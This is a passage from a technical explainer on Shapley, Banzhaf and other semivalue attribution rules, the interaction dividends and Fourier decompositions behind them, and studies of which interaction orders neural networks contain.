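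Beta distributions connect these cases smoothly. Kwon and Zou (2021) introduced them in *Beta Shapley* for a related problem, in which the players are training examples and v(S) is the performance of a model trained on the examples in S. They wanted to give more weight to small sets. In tests with 200 examples, a tenth of them mislabelled, the marginal contributions of correctly labelled and mislabelled examples differed clearly in small sets but were hard to tell apart in sets of more than about 150.

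Kwon and Zou's formula reverses the usual order of the two parameters. Statisticians write the density of Beta(α, β) as proportional to t^(α−1)(1 − t)^(β−1), while Kwon and Zou's formula has t^(β−1)(1 − t)^(α−1). Their Beta(16, 1) therefore concentrates t near 0 and gives more weight to small sets, whereas a standard statistics library given the same parameters would concentrate t near 1. *Seeing Through Distractions* (2026) uses the same reversed order. *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also attaches β to t, but prints the exponents with the wrong sign, as 1 − β and 1 − α. As printed, the formula does not define a probability distribution when either parameter is 2 or more.

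In Kwon and Zou's parameter order, Beta(1, β) gives each member of a k-way group the share β/(β + k − 1), and Beta(α, 1) gives 1/C(α + k − 1, k − 1). Both shares equal 1/k when α = β = 1. The table applies some of these rules to the five-feature model, whose dividends are 3 for a, 2 for {a, b} and 20 for {b, c, d, e}.

| Rule | Share, k = 2 | Share, k = 4 | a | b | c, d, e (each) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
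| Feature alone (t = 0) | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Beta(4, 1) | 1/5 | 1/35 | 3.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 6.1 |
| Banzhaf (t = 1/2) | 1/2 | 1/8 | 4 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 15 |
| Shapley (t uniform) | 1/2 | 1/4 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 25 |
| Beta(1, 4) | 4/5 | 4/7 | 4.6 | 13.0 | 11.4 | 51.9 |
| Leave-one-out (t = 1) | 1 | 1 | 5 | 22 | 20 | 87 |

The leave-one-out scores sum to more than three times the output because leave-one-out gives the full four-way dividend to each of the four features.

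### What no semivalue can do

Efficiency requires the k members of a group to receive the whole dividend between them, so each member's share q_k must be 1/k for every k. Only the uniform distribution has these moments, so Shapley is the only efficient semivalue.

Kwon and Zou argue that efficiency is not essential in machine learning because multiplying every Shapley score by a constant breaks it without changing the ranking. That is true, but it does not justify using other semivalues. A rescaled Shapley value is not a semivalue, since it violates projection, and it ranks features as Shapley does. Other semivalues can rank them differently, so using one has to be justified by a better ranking.

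Shapley and Banzhaf both give each feature in a pair half of the pair's dividend, so t averages 1/2 under both. For any semivalue with this average, q_k is at least 1/2^(k−1), because by Jensen's inequality the average of t^(k−1) is at least the (k−1)th power of the average of t. It is also at most 1/2, because t^(k−1) never exceeds t when k is 2 or more. Banzhaf attains the lower limit, so it discounts large groups the most among semivalues that split pairs evenly. The upper limit is attained by taking t = 0 half of the time and t = 1 the other half, which gives the plain average of the feature-alone and leave-one-out scores. Under this rule, b scores 11.

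The lower limit holds only if the rule is defined for every number of players. Machine-learning papers often use "semivalue" more loosely. *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* (2026) allows any probability distribution over the size of S, for a fixed number of players. Li, Yu and Low (2026), in *TreeGrad-Ranker*, call these looser rules probabilistic values and reserve "semivalue" for those that also give consistent scores when an irrelevant player joins.

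In the five-feature example, suppose a rule averages only over sets S of exactly two of the other four features. Each of the four is in S half the time, so each member of a pair gets half the pair's dividend. Each member of a trio gets 1/6 of the trio's dividend, less than Banzhaf's 1/4, and members of a four-way group get nothing, because S never holds three features. Feature a scores 4, b scores 1, and c, d and e score 0. No distribution of t could produce these shares, because if t averages 1/2, t² must average at least 1/4. The rule works for five features but cannot be extended consistently to six.

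### One polynomial per feature

Each feature has a polynomial from which one can read off its score under every semivalue. For feature i, let

g_i(t) = the sum of m(T) t^(|T|−1) over all groups T that contain i.

The coefficient of t^(k−1) is the total of i's dividends of order k. A semivalue score is the average of g_i(t) over the rule's distribution of t. For the five-feature model,

g_a(t) = 3 + 2t

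g_b(t) = 2t + 20t³

and c, d and e each have 20t³. Setting t = 1/2 gives the Banzhaf scores, and integrating from 0 to 1 gives the Shapley scores.

The polynomials for a and b cross where 20t³ = 3, at t ≈ 0.53. A weighted Banzhaf value therefore ranks a first if p is below about 0.53 and b first if p is above it. The Banzhaf value has p = 0.5, slightly below the crossing point, so it ranks a first. Any other semivalue ranks b above a when q_4 is greater than 0.15. The pair's dividend adds the same amount to both scores, so it doesn't affect their ranking.

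The curves also show which rankings do not depend on the choice of semivalue. The polynomial for b exceeds the one for c by 2t, which is never negative, so no semivalue ranks c above b. In general, all semivalues agree on the order of two features exactly when the features' curves do not cross between 0 and 1. If the curves cross, at least two weighted Banzhaf values order the features differently.

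Adding the five polynomials gives 3 + 4t + 80t³, which is 15 at t = 1/2, 87 at t = 1, and 25 on average over the interval. This sum is the rate at which the expected output grows as the chance t of seeing each feature rises. It also explains a result of Dubey and colleagues on how far the sum of a semivalue's scores can be from the game's total worth. In a game that never falls as players join and is worth 1 in total, the sum of the polynomials is never negative and averages 1, so if the density of t never exceeds M, the scores add up to at most M. There is no such limit when all the mass is at one point, as with Banzhaf scores, which add up to about 8 in a majority vote among 101 voters, although the game is worth 1.

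*TN-SHAP-G* (Heidari and Rabusseau, 2026) uses the polynomial g_i(t) to compute Shapley values. The polynomial has degree at most n − 1, so its values at n points determine it, and integrating it gives the Shapley value. But each value of g_i(t) is an average over all 2^(n−1) sets of other features, so the method first fits a tensor network, a collection of small linked arrays that together approximate the table of 2^n outputs, and evaluates the polynomial on that. On molecules small enough for an exact check, its scores had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the true Shapley values after as few as 50 runs of the model.

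An earlier version of the method, in *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* (Heidari, Li and Rabusseau, 2026), guarantees that if the approximation is within ε of the model on every masked input, each Shapley score is within 2ε of its true value. The same bound holds for any semivalue, because the proof uses only the fact that the weights sum to one. Heidari and colleagues also write that the values along the diagonal, where every feature has the same t, fully determine the function. This is an overstatement, because those values determine only the total dividend of each order. For example, dividends of +10 and −10 for two pairs that share feature i cancel in g_i, so no semivalue score for i can reveal them.

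Recovering a polynomial from its values can also cause large numerical errors. In *TreeGrad-Ranker*, Li and colleagues trace the errors of Linear TreeShap, a popular algorithm for decision trees, to this step. Linear TreeShap's error in computing Shapley values was up to 10^15 times that of their own method, which avoids the step.

### Learning the weights from data

One way to choose among the infinitely many semivalues is to compare their results. *WeightedSHAP* (Kwon and Zou, 2022) does this separately for each input. It estimates every feature's average marginal contribution for each size of S, combines these averages under each weighting on a short list, and keeps the weighting that scores best on a measure the user picks. The list consists of the feature-alone score, the leave-one-out score and a range of Beta weightings, including Beta(1, 1), which is Shapley. The paper counts 13 candidates,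 but its appendix lists 12.

Their default measure is how quickly the top-ranked features recover the prediction. To compute it, they rank the features by absolute score, reveal them one at a time from the top, and add up the distances between the output after each step and the full output. A lower total is better.

In the five-feature model, the Banzhaf ranking starts with a, then b. Adding the features in ranked order gives outputs of 3, 5, 5, 5 and 25, whose distances from 25 add up to 82. The Shapley ranking puts a last, which gives outputs of 0, 0, 0, 20 and 25 and a total of 80. Leave-one-out also totals 80, even though its scores sum to 87 instead of 25, because it gives the same ranking and the measure depends only on the ranking. A weighted Banzhaf value with p = 0.55 puts a second, behind b, and has the worst total, 85.

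Kwon and Zou motivate WeightedSHAP with a linear model of 100 equally correlated features. At a correlation of 0.6, Shapley scored 1.65 on the recovery measure, where lower is better, leave-one-out scored 1.49 and WeightedSHAP scored 0.77. Leave-one-out ranked features better than Shapley but was the hardest to estimate, with an error of 9.23 against 6.16 for Shapley and 7.90 for WeightedSHAP. This is an odd test of how to weight interactions, because a linear model has none. The rules differ here only because features are masked with the conditional average. Under the interventional average, all semivalues would give identical scores.

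The main experiments used gradient-boosted trees on four regression datasets, including wine quality and aircraft wing noise, and eight classification datasets, one of them synthetic. Kwon and Zou tripled the number of features in the real datasets by adding ones that correlated with the originals but had no direct bearing on the answer. WeightedSHAP recovered predictions faster than Shapley and a third method, marginal contribution feature importance. On the wing-noise data, ten features picked by WeightedSHAP predicted the true answer with a mean squared error of 0.53, which the Shapley ranking did not reach with any number of features. Both rankings end with every feature included, so those ten features must have predicted better than the full set, presumably because they left out some of the added features.

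The faster recovery is weak evidence because WeightedSHAP picks the best of its candidates by this measure on the same input. Shapley is one of the candidates, so WeightedSHAP can never do worse than Shapley. The errors against the true answers are better evidence because they were not used to pick the candidate. Kwon and Zou acknowledge that there is no agreed measure of a good attribution, and report that no single method did well both when adding the top features first and when removing them first.

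They also found that the best weighting depends on the problem. Small sets were more informative for training examples, but large sets were sometimes more informative for features. A user who uses a weighting from one setting in the other could miss the interactions that matter most.

### Can any weighting rank features well?

Two papers from 2026 argue that the problem comes from linearity, which all semivalues share, so better weights cannot fix it. In *TreeGrad-Ranker*, Li and colleagues look for a set of features that keeps the output high when the features are shown and leaves it low when they are hidden. They prove that for any linear rule there are two sets that no test based on the scores can reliably compare, and that in the worst case such a test does no better than guessing. This happens because a linear rule reduces 2^n outputs to n scores, so many different models get the same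 scores. The proof doesn't show how often such failures occur in trained models, and any other linear summary of the same length would have the same weakness.

Both papers also give a result that is more informative about ordinary cases. Ranking features by a semivalue is equivalent to finding the sum of single-feature terms that best fits v and ranking the features by their terms. The choice of semivalue determines how much each masked input counts in the fit, and Banzhaf counts them all equally. The ranking is as good as this additive approximation, which becomes poor when most of the output comes from large groups of features.

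*Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution*, by Li and colleagues, gives a small example of how ranking features by Shapley value can go wrong. The paper scores a ranking by revealing the features from the top down and adding up the outputs at each step. In each of two four-player games, the Shapley ranking is the best possible. When the games are added together, the Shapley scores also add, as linearity requires, but the resulting ranking is the worst possible for the combined game. Random search found this example almost immediately, so such cases are not rare among arbitrary games, but this doesn't show how common they are for trained models, which are not arbitrary games.

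Both papers propose nonlinear replacements and report better results on rankings of this kind. TreeGrad-Ranker's advantage has a caveat much like WeightedSHAP's, because it directly optimises an objective closely related to the measures used to test it.

### Efficient rules with unequal shares

A rule can also be efficient without splitting dividends equally. The Harsanyi set contains every rule that splits each dividend among the members of its group with non-negative weights that sum to one. All these rules are efficient because they distribute each dividend in full, and Shapley is the one that always splits equally. The set also includes rules based on a non-uniform distribution over orders. Under such a rule, a member's share of a dividend is the probability that it comes last among the group's members, and these probabilities sum to one.

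A rule that gives the members of a group unequal shares of the group's dividend cannot be a semivalue. If only one group in a game has a nonzero dividend, its members are interchangeable, so a symmetric rule must give them equal shares. Every game is a sum of such games, so by linearity the shares are equal in all games. A rule with unequal shares must therefore treat features differently by name, let the shares depend on v, or use information that v does not contain.

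Proportional Shapley values let the shares depend on v. Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and colleagues (2025), in *Unveil Sources of Uncertainty*, use them to explain why a model's prediction interval is wide or narrow. Each member's share of a dividend is proportional to the absolute value of v for that member alone:

share of i in T = |v(i)| / the sum of |v(j)| over all j in T.

They compute these scores next to the ordinary Shapley values and treat agreement between the two rankings as a sign that the choice of rule matters little. In the five-feature model, feature a would receive the whole dividend of the pair {a, b}, because b alone is worth 0. The formula is undefined for a group whose effect appears only when every member is present. The dividend of 20 is an example, because b, c, d and e are all worth 0 alone and the formula would have to divide by zero.

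Proportional shares are better at giving little or no credit to irrelevant features that correlate with relevant ones. Il Idrissi and colleagues divide the output variance of the model X₁ + X₂ among three features, the third of which the model does not use but which has correlation ρ with X₁. Shapley gives the unused feature ρ²/4 of the variance, or 16% when ρ is 0.8. A proportional rule based on how much explained variance is lost when a feature is removed gives the unused feature nothing and splits the variance equally between the other two.

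*Aumann-SHAP* (Belahcen and Mussard, 2026) takes the third route and uses information outside v. It explains the change in a model's output between two inputs, such as a rejected loan application and an altered version that the model accepts. Here v contains only the outputs for inputs where each feature has either its old or its new value. Aumann-SHAP also moves each feature between those values in small steps and shares out the dividend according to how it builds up along the way.

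For the function x₁x₂² + x₃, with all three features going from 0 to 1, the pair x₁, x₂ has a dividend of 1. Shapley gives each of them 1/2. If both move together in a straight line, the slopes at position t are t² with respect to x₁ and 2t² with respect to x₂. Integrating from 0 to 1 gives shares of 1/3 and 2/3, which Aumann-SHAP approaches as the steps get smaller. Belahcen and Mussard call the equal split biased by comparison, which presumes that the straight line is the right path. The function x₁x₂ + x₃ has the same v and dividends, but its straight-line shares are 1/2 and 1/2, so no rule that uses only v could reproduce Aumann-SHAP's shares for both functions.

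In a test on 138 loan applicants, who had about two and a half changed features each on average, Aumann-SHAP ranked the features differently from the equal split in 17 cases, or 12.3%. Its shares can be negative, which puts it outside the Harsanyi set. In a heart-disease model, three features had a joint dividend of 0.0103. The equal split gave cholesterol 0.0034 of it. Aumann-SHAP gave cholesterol −0.0044, so the other two features together received more than the whole dividend. Belahcen and Mussard conclude that cholesterol suppresses the interaction and that the equal split could mislead a doctor. The −0.0044 is cholesterol's share of one three-way term along one path between two patients. Its total effect on the prediction also depends on its own dividend and on those of the other groups that include it.

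## Why the order of an interaction depends on how it is written down

A dividend counts toward the output only when every member of its group is visible, and only one list of dividends reproduces the model's output on every masked input. Terms that count when at least one member of the group is visible, or when an odd number are, can reproduce the same outputs just as exactly. Each kind of term gives its own list of groups and sizes, and a model dominated by one large group in the first list may have much more weight on single features in another. Whether a model is "high-order" therefore depends on both the function and the way it is written as a sum.

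Three functions of k features show how much the lists can differ. AND is 1 when all k features are visible, OR is 1 when at least one is, and parity is 1 when an odd number are; each is 0 otherwise. The only nonzero dividend of AND is 1, for the whole group, so each member scores 1/k under Shapley and 1/2^(k−1) under Banzhaf.

### OR has dividends of every order

In an OR of k features, every non-empty group T has a nonzero dividend, equal to (−1)^(|T|+1). This is 1 for single features, −1 for pairs, 1 for triples, and so on. The Möbius formula adds up the outputs of all subsets of T with alternating signs, and the sum would be zero if every output were 1. Because the empty set's output is 0, its term of (−1)^|T| is missing from the sum, which leaves (−1)^(|T|+1).

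The complaint detector that gives 10 to any message with "terrible" or "awful" is the case k = 2, multiplied by 10. A detector with ten such words would have 1,023 dividends, 968 of them of order three or more. Yet the rule "any of these ten words" is no more complicated than "all of these ten words", which has one dividend.

The scores are easier to compute from marginal contributions. Feature i changes OR from 0 to 1 only when it joins a set that contains none of the other k − 1 members. If the set includes each other feature independently with probability t, this happens with probability (1 − t)^(k−1). For AND, the corresponding probability is t^(k−1). Shapley averages over a uniform t, which gives 1/k for both functions, and Banzhaf sets t = 1/2, which gives 1/2^(k−1) for both. So Shapley and Banzhaf each score OR and AND alike, although OR has 2^k − 1 nonzero dividends and AND has one.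 O'Donnell's textbook *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2021) gives the Banzhaf equality as an example of "influence", the probability that flipping one input changes the result of a yes-or-no function.

Most other semivalues score AND and OR differently. Leave-one-out gives each member of an AND a score of 1 and each member of an OR a score of 0, because masking one of several sufficient features leaves the output unchanged. The feature-alone score does the reverse. A semivalue scores AND and OR alike for every k only if its distribution of t is symmetric about 1/2. Beta(4, 1) is far from symmetric. It gives each member of a four-way AND 1/35 and each member of a four-way OR 4/7, so its steep discount on the AND does not extend to all interactions.

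### Counting from the full input

AND and OR are the same function seen from opposite ends. Game theorists express this with the dual game, which Il Idrissi and colleagues define as

w(A) = v(N) − v(N without A).

The dual's value at a feature set A is the output lost by masking the features in A and leaving the rest visible. For a k-way OR, masking A loses the output only if A contains all k features, so the dual of OR is AND. For a k-way AND, masking any one of the k features loses the output, so the dual of AND is OR.

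Adding i to A in the dual game has the same effect as adding i to the other features outside A in the original game. If A includes each feature with probability t, the set of features outside A includes each with probability 1 − t. A semivalue therefore gives the dual game the same scores that its mirror image, which replaces t with 1 − t, gives the original game. Shapley and Banzhaf are their own mirror images, and leave-one-out is the mirror image of the feature-alone score.

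The dividends do change. A dividend of D for a group T becomes D times an OR on T, so the dual dividend of a group R is (−1)^(|R|+1) times the sum of the original dividends of R and every group that contains it. In the five-feature model, the three dividends of 3, 2 and 20 become 17 nonzero dual dividends. Those of the single features equal their leave-one-out scores, which are 5 for a, 22 for b, and 20 each for c, d and e. The pair c, d has a dual dividend of −20, because masking either feature loses 20 and masking both still loses only 20.

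One analyst could say that most of this model's output comes from an interaction among four features that have no effect separately. Another, starting from the full input, could say that each of the four matters a lot on its own and that the interactions only correct for overlapping losses. Both descriptions are exact, and they lead to the same scores. For example, b's Shapley score from the dual dividends is 22 − 1 − 30 + 20 − 5 = 6.

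The choice between the two games matters for rules that are not semivalues. The proportional rule fails on the dividend of 20 in the original game, but it works in the dual, where b, c, d and e are each worth at least 20 alone.

AND and OR terms can also be used together. In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) split a language model's output on each masked input into two parts, one written as a sum of AND terms and the other as a sum of OR terms. For "The service was terrible and the food was awful", they treat "terrible" and "awful" as an OR. In the complaint detector, a single OR term of 10 would replace the dividends of 10, 10 and −10.

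Using both AND and OR terms gives shorter lists, but the list is no longer unique. With n features there are now about 2^(n+1) terms to fit 2^n outputs, and every way of splitting the outputs between AND and OR terms matches them exactly. Qin and colleagues choose the split that minimizes the sum of the terms' absolute sizes, but more than one split can reach that minimum. Take a model that adds 1 for feature a and 1 for feature b. An AND and an OR on the pair, each of size 1, give the same outputs, which are 0 with neither feature visible, 1 with one, and 2 with both. The absolute sizes add up to 2 in both versions, so the criterion allows the same model to be described with no interactions or with two pairwise terms.

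### Parity, where the dividends grow

Double negatives in ordinary language work much like parity. In *Learning to Understand*, Kang, Erginbas and colleagues (2024) computed the dividends of a sentiment model on the review "Her acting never fails to impress". The words "never" and "fails" each had a strongly negative dividend, and the pair had a strongly positive one. If each negation reversed the meaning, the sentiment would depend only on whether the number of negations was odd or even.

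To find the dividends of parity, write it as (1 − (−1)^|R|)/2 for a set R of visible features. The constant half cancels in the Möbius formula for a non-empty group T. In the other half, the alternating signs of the formula and of parity combine to give every subset the same sign, so all 2^|T| subsets add up instead of cancelling. The dividend is

m(T) = (−2)^(|T|−1).

Single features have a dividend of 1, pairs −2, triples 4 and groups of four −8. With ten features, the absolute values of the dividends add up to 29,524, although the output is always 0 or 1.

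Banzhaf gives each member of a group T a share of 1/2^(|T|−1) of the group's dividend m(T), and this share shrinks at exactly the rate at which these dividends grow. Each member therefore gets 1 from a group of odd size and −1 from a group of even size, so a group of ten changes a member's score by as much, in absolute terms, as the feature's own dividend does. When k is at least 2, each feature belongs to equally many groups of odd and even size, so its Banzhaf score is 0.

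Adding i to a set S changes parity by +1 if S contains an even number of the other members and by −1 if it contains an odd number. This change is a product with one factor for each other member, −1 if the member is in S and +1 if not. Each other member is in S independently with probability t, so each factor averages (1 − t) − t = 1 − 2t, and i's expected marginal contribution is (1 − 2t)^(k−1). Averaging this over t gives both scores.

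At t = 1/2 this is 0 when k is at least 2. For Shapley, t is uniform between 0 and 1, so 1 − 2t is uniform between −1 and 1. Each member's Shapley score is the average of its (k − 1)th power, which is 1/k when k is odd and 0 when k is even. Efficiency gives the same result. Revealing the features one by one changes the output by +1, −1, +1 and so on, which adds up to 1 when k is odd and 0 when k is even, and the members share this total equally because they are interchangeable. *On Shapley Values and Threshold Intervals* (Kalai and Lifshitz, 2025) credits Owen with the formula that expresses the Shapley value as an average over t.

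The features that score 0 here still affect the output. Adding or removing any one of them changes parity on every masked input, so each has an influence of 1, the largest possible. Their Banzhaf values are 0 because the increases and decreases cancel in the average. Influence and the Banzhaf value are equal for functions that never decrease when a feature is added, such as AND and OR.

### The Fourier decomposition

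A third exact decomposition uses parity functions as its terms. For a group T, the function (−1)^|S∩T| is 1 if the visible set S holds an even number of T's features and −1 if it holds an odd number. Every value function is a weighted sum of these 2^n functions:

v(S) = the sum of F(T) (−1)^|S∩T| over all groups T,

F(T) = the average of v(S) (−1)^|S∩T| over all 2^n sets S.

The weight F(T) is the Fourier coefficient of T. O'Donnell shows that the parity functions are orthonormal, because the product of two of them is the parity function of the features in exactly one of the two groups, and every parity function except the one for the empty group averages 0 over all masked inputs. The output therefore has only one list of coefficients. Their squares, leaving out the empty group, add up to the variance of the output over all masked inputs, and dividends have no comparable rule.

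Adding i to S reverses the sign of each parity function whose group contains i, a change of −2(−1)^|S∩T|. The argument used for parity then gives the average as −2(1 − 2t)^(|T|−1), so the polynomial from which every semivalue score of i follows is

g_i(t) = −2 × the sum of F(T) (1 − 2t)^(|T|−1) over all T that contain i.

Setting t = 1/2 removes every term except the one for i alone, and integrating from 0 to 1 removes the groups of even size:

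Banzhaf score of i = −2 F(i)

Shapley score of i = −2 × the sum of F(T)/|T| over all T of odd size that contain i

In *SPEX*, Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) derive the same two formulas from the dividends. Their method searches for the few large Fourier coefficients of a language model. They use these partly because the dividends, which *Learning to Understand* searched for, are not orthogonal and so amplify noise in the outputs.

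Even-sized groups drop out of the Shapley formula because the Shapley value is the same for a game and its dual. The two games have the same coefficients for odd-sized groups, but their coefficients for non-empty even-sized groups have opposite signs. A linear rule that gives a game and its dual the same scores cannot depend on coefficients that change sign between them.

### How Banzhaf can use one coefficient and every dividend

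The Banzhaf score of i uses a single Fourier coefficient and no others, yet it also pays out part of every dividend that i belongs to. The two statements fit together because the decompositions cut the output differently. The function that is 1 when feature j is visible and 0 otherwise equals one half minus half of j's parity function. A k-way dividend is a product of k such functions, and multiplying them out gives 2^k parity terms of equal size, one for each subset of the group. In general,

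F(T) = (−1)^|T| × the sum of m(R)/2^|R| over all R that contain T.

The coefficient of i alone is therefore minus the sum of 1/2^k of every k-way dividend that involves i. Multiplying by −2 changes each weight to 1/2^(k−1), which is Banzhaf's share. *SPEX*, by Kang and colleagues, uses the reverse formula to recover the dividends from the coefficients: m(T) is (−2)^|T| times the sum of F(R) over all R that contain T.

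The table breaks down the five-feature model by order in three ways. The two dividend columns each add up to the full output of 25.

| Order | Total of the dividends | Total of the dual dividends | Share of the variance in Fourier terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 87 | 40% |
| 2 | 2 | −122 | 33% |
| 3 | 0 | 80 | 21% |
| 4 | 20 | −20 | 5% |

A four-way dividend supplies 80% of this model's output, but the four-way Fourier coefficient accounts for only 5% of the output's variance, and single features account for 40%. The percentages differ because the dividends break down the output on the unaltered input, while the variance measures how much the output changes across masked inputs, where b, c, d and e are all visible only one time in sixteen.

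The choice also affects other findings about structure. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reports that interactions in language models are often "hierarchical", meaning that a group with a large Fourier coefficient tends to contain smaller groups whose coefficients are also large. A single AND term fits this pattern exactly, because all subsets of its features have Fourier coefficients of the same size. Written in dividends, the same term is one interaction with no smaller ones inside it. The finding is evidence against pure parity terms, but it does not show that these models build large interactions out of small ones.

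The three functions look like this for k = 3. Each entry for a single feature applies to all three features, and each entry for a pair applies to all three pairs.

| | AND | OR | Parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dividend, single feature | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Dividend, pair | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| Dividend, trio | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Fourier coefficient, empty group | 1/8 | 7/8 | 1/2 |
| Fourier coefficient, single feature | −1/8 | −1/8 | 0 |
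| Fourier coefficient, pair | 1/8 | −1/8 | 0 |
| Fourier coefficient, trio | −1/8 | −1/8 | −1/2 |
| Shapley score of each feature | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Banzhaf score of each feature | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 |

AND's only nonzero dividend is third-order, but the three-way Fourier term accounts for just a seventh of its variance. For parity, all the variance is in the three-way Fourier term, while the dividends are spread over all three orders. The Shapley scores are the same for all three functions, because efficiency gives each feature 1/3 whenever three interchangeable features together raise the output from 0 to 1.

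For two features, *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (2019) treats AND and OR as the same interaction, parity (XOR), with different single-feature effects added. The pair's Fourier coefficient is 1/4 for AND, −1/4 for OR and −1/2 for parity, so AND and OR differ in sign. If an interaction is whatever single-feature effects cannot explain, as the paper proposes, then every pairwise interaction between two yes-or-no inputs is a multiple of XOR.

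The highest order present is the same for dividends, dual dividends and Fourier coefficients. If no larger group containing T has a nonzero term, then m(T) equals (−2)^|T| F(T), and the dual dividend has the same absolute value as m(T). This is little help in practice, because even a tiny dividend for the full set of n features makes the highest order n.

### What it means to say that Banzhaf discounts high-order interactions

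The claim is correct for dividends, and also for OR terms, which give each member the same share as a dividend of the same size. Adding a parity term over two or more features does not change its members' Banzhaf scores, and changes their Shapley scores only if the number of members is odd. The claim that Shapley values distribute every interaction in full is also about dividends. It fails for two features whose only effect is XOR, which get 0 under both rules.

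The claim also does not imply that Banzhaf scores come mostly from small groups, or that Banzhaf gives less credit than Shapley to a feature that acts only through large ones. Kalai and Lifshitz describe a vote among n people where the majority wins unless the margin is below n^(2/3). In that case the first voter, the judge, decides. With a million voters, the judge decides whenever the margin is below 10,000. A proposal with 495,000 supporters or fewer always fails, so every group of that size or smaller has a dividend of 0.

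Under Banzhaf, each of the other voters is in favour with probability 1/2. The margin is typically around 1,000, so the judge nearly always decides and has a Banzhaf score of almost exactly 1. Under Shapley, t is uniform, and the margin falls below 10,000 only when t is between about 0.495 and 0.505, so the judge scores about 0.01. Banzhaf discounts high-order dividends more steeply than Shapley, yet it gives the judge a score about a hundred times as large. That score comes entirely from dividends of order above 495,000, which are so numerous, and some so large, that their total isn't small even after the discount. In Fourier terms, the same voting rule is almost purely first-order, because the judge's first-order coefficient accounts for nearly all of its variance.

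## Which orders of interaction neural networks contain

Shapley and Banzhaf scores differ only when groups of three or more features have dividends, so it matters how much of a real network's output comes from such groups. Direct measurements do not show large groups dominating, even though deep networks combine their inputs through many layers. They find a few dozen sizeable terms per input. The most reproducible involve one or two features, and the positive and negative terms for larger groups mostly cancel. But these measurements cover only about ten features at a time, and several choices in how they are made affect which orders appear.

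### Measuring every group among ten features

Computing every dividend exactly takes 1,024 runs of the model for ten features and 8,192 for thirteen, so researchers compute dividends for only a few parts of the input. Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026), in *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, lay a five-by-five grid over an early layer of an image network and keep the ten blocks with the strongest average activation. They mask a block by replacing its values with a fixed baseline vector. In a text prompt they choose ten words or phrases by hand, and in a 3D model of a motorbike they use nine parts, such as the seat and the front wheel.

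The other fifteen blocks of the image stay visible throughout, so dividends that involve them appear at a lower order. If the features in a set R are always visible, the measured dividend of a group T is the sum of the true dividends of T ∪ S over all subsets S of R. For example, if an analyst masks only a, b and c in the five-feature model and leaves d and e visible, the four-way dividend of 20 appears as a dividend of the pair b, c. Treating a phrase as one feature also lowers the measured order, since an interaction among the words inside it counts as order one.

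Noise, by contrast, adds most to high-order interactions. *Defining and Extracting generalizable interaction primitives from DNNs* (2024) proves that independent errors of variance s² in the outputs become an error of variance 2^k s² in a k-way dividend. A network gives the same output every time it runs on the same masked input, so these errors are small, irregular differences in output between one masked input and the next. *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game* (2023) mentions variations in texture as one cause.

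There are also far more medium-sized groups of features than single features. With ten features, errors of equal size in all 1,024 outputs add nearly 120 times as much total absolute effect to the six-way dividends as to the single-feature ones. About half of this effect is positive and half negative. A network with only small irregularities could therefore appear to have many high-order interactions that cancel out. In a related result, *Explaining Generalization Power of a DNN Using Interactive Concepts* (2023) found that when random noise was added to the inputs of trained networks, the variance of the dividends grew roughly exponentially with their order.

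The orders found also depend on which output is analyzed. The Go paper shows that when a network's output saturates, meaning it stops rising as evidence accumulates, describing it with only AND terms produces effects that grow with order. An OR of many features is an extreme case because its output saturates as soon as one feature is visible. Zhang and colleagues use the log odds of the correct class or next word, log(p/(1 − p)), which keep rising as the probability p approaches 1.

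### A few dozen terms out of two thousand

Zhang and colleagues write the output as a sum of AND and OR terms. With ten features there are 2,048 candidate terms for 1,024 outputs, so many combinations fit the outputs exactly. Like Qin and colleagues, they choose the combination with the smallest total absolute size, but they allow an error in each output of up to 2% of the average gap between the unmasked and fully masked outputs.

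They did this for 1,000 ImageNet photographs with the image networks VGG-16 and ResNet-18, 34 and 50, and for 100 motorbikes with PointNet, a network for 3D shapes. They also used 100 sentences with open language models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters from the Qwen2.5, DeepSeek-R1-distilled and Phi-4 families. On average, 10.2 to 79.1 terms per input were larger than the tolerance, depending on the model. The 100 largest terms reproduced the outputs on the masked inputs with an R² of 0.997, where 1 is a perfect match. Larger models did not need noticeably more terms.

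Part of this sparsity comes from the method, since minimising the total absolute size always has a solution with at most 1,024 nonzero terms, even for a table of random numbers. The method doesn't guarantee the further reduction to 79 or fewer, so that reduction is a finding about the networks. Sparsity is weak evidence about the order of interactions, though, because a model whose whole output came from one ten-way term would be as sparse as possible.

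The tolerance is a bigger problem for detecting high-order interactions. A six-way dividend is a signed sum of 64 outputs, so changing each output by up to 2% of the typical output can change the dividend by up to 128% of it, if the changes match the signs in the sum. The fit can therefore omit a six-way dividend as large as the whole output if it comes from small fluctuations across the masked inputs, along with the other dividends those fluctuations create. Whether the network contains these dividends depends on whether the fluctuations count as part of its behaviour.

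Dropping the ripple barely changes attribution scores. If every output changes by at most 2%, a feature's marginal contributions change by at most 4%, and so does its score under any semivalue. The ripple's large dividends nearly cancel when a semivalue adds them up, so a list of dividends can look dominated by high orders even when the scores come almost entirely from low ones.

Other evidence of sparsity does not depend on the penalised fit. *HarsanyiNet* (2023), from the same research group, computed all 2^n ordinary dividends for trained networks and found that only a few were large and most were close to zero. This agrees with the earlier finding by Ren and colleagues that fewer than a hundred are usually enough. *Layerwise Change of Knowledge in Neural Networks* (2024) counted about 45.6 large AND and OR terms per image on CIFAR-10, but noted that sparsity had not yet been proved for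 the two types combined.

### Does theory rule out high orders?

The first proof that AND terms must be sparse cannot settle which orders of interaction networks contain, because it assumes that the network has no interactions above some order M. *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* (2024) lists this as the first of the proof's three conditions. The stated reason is that such interactions usually represent overfitted patterns, which real applications do not need. That may be right, but it needs to be tested by measuring the interactions in networks.

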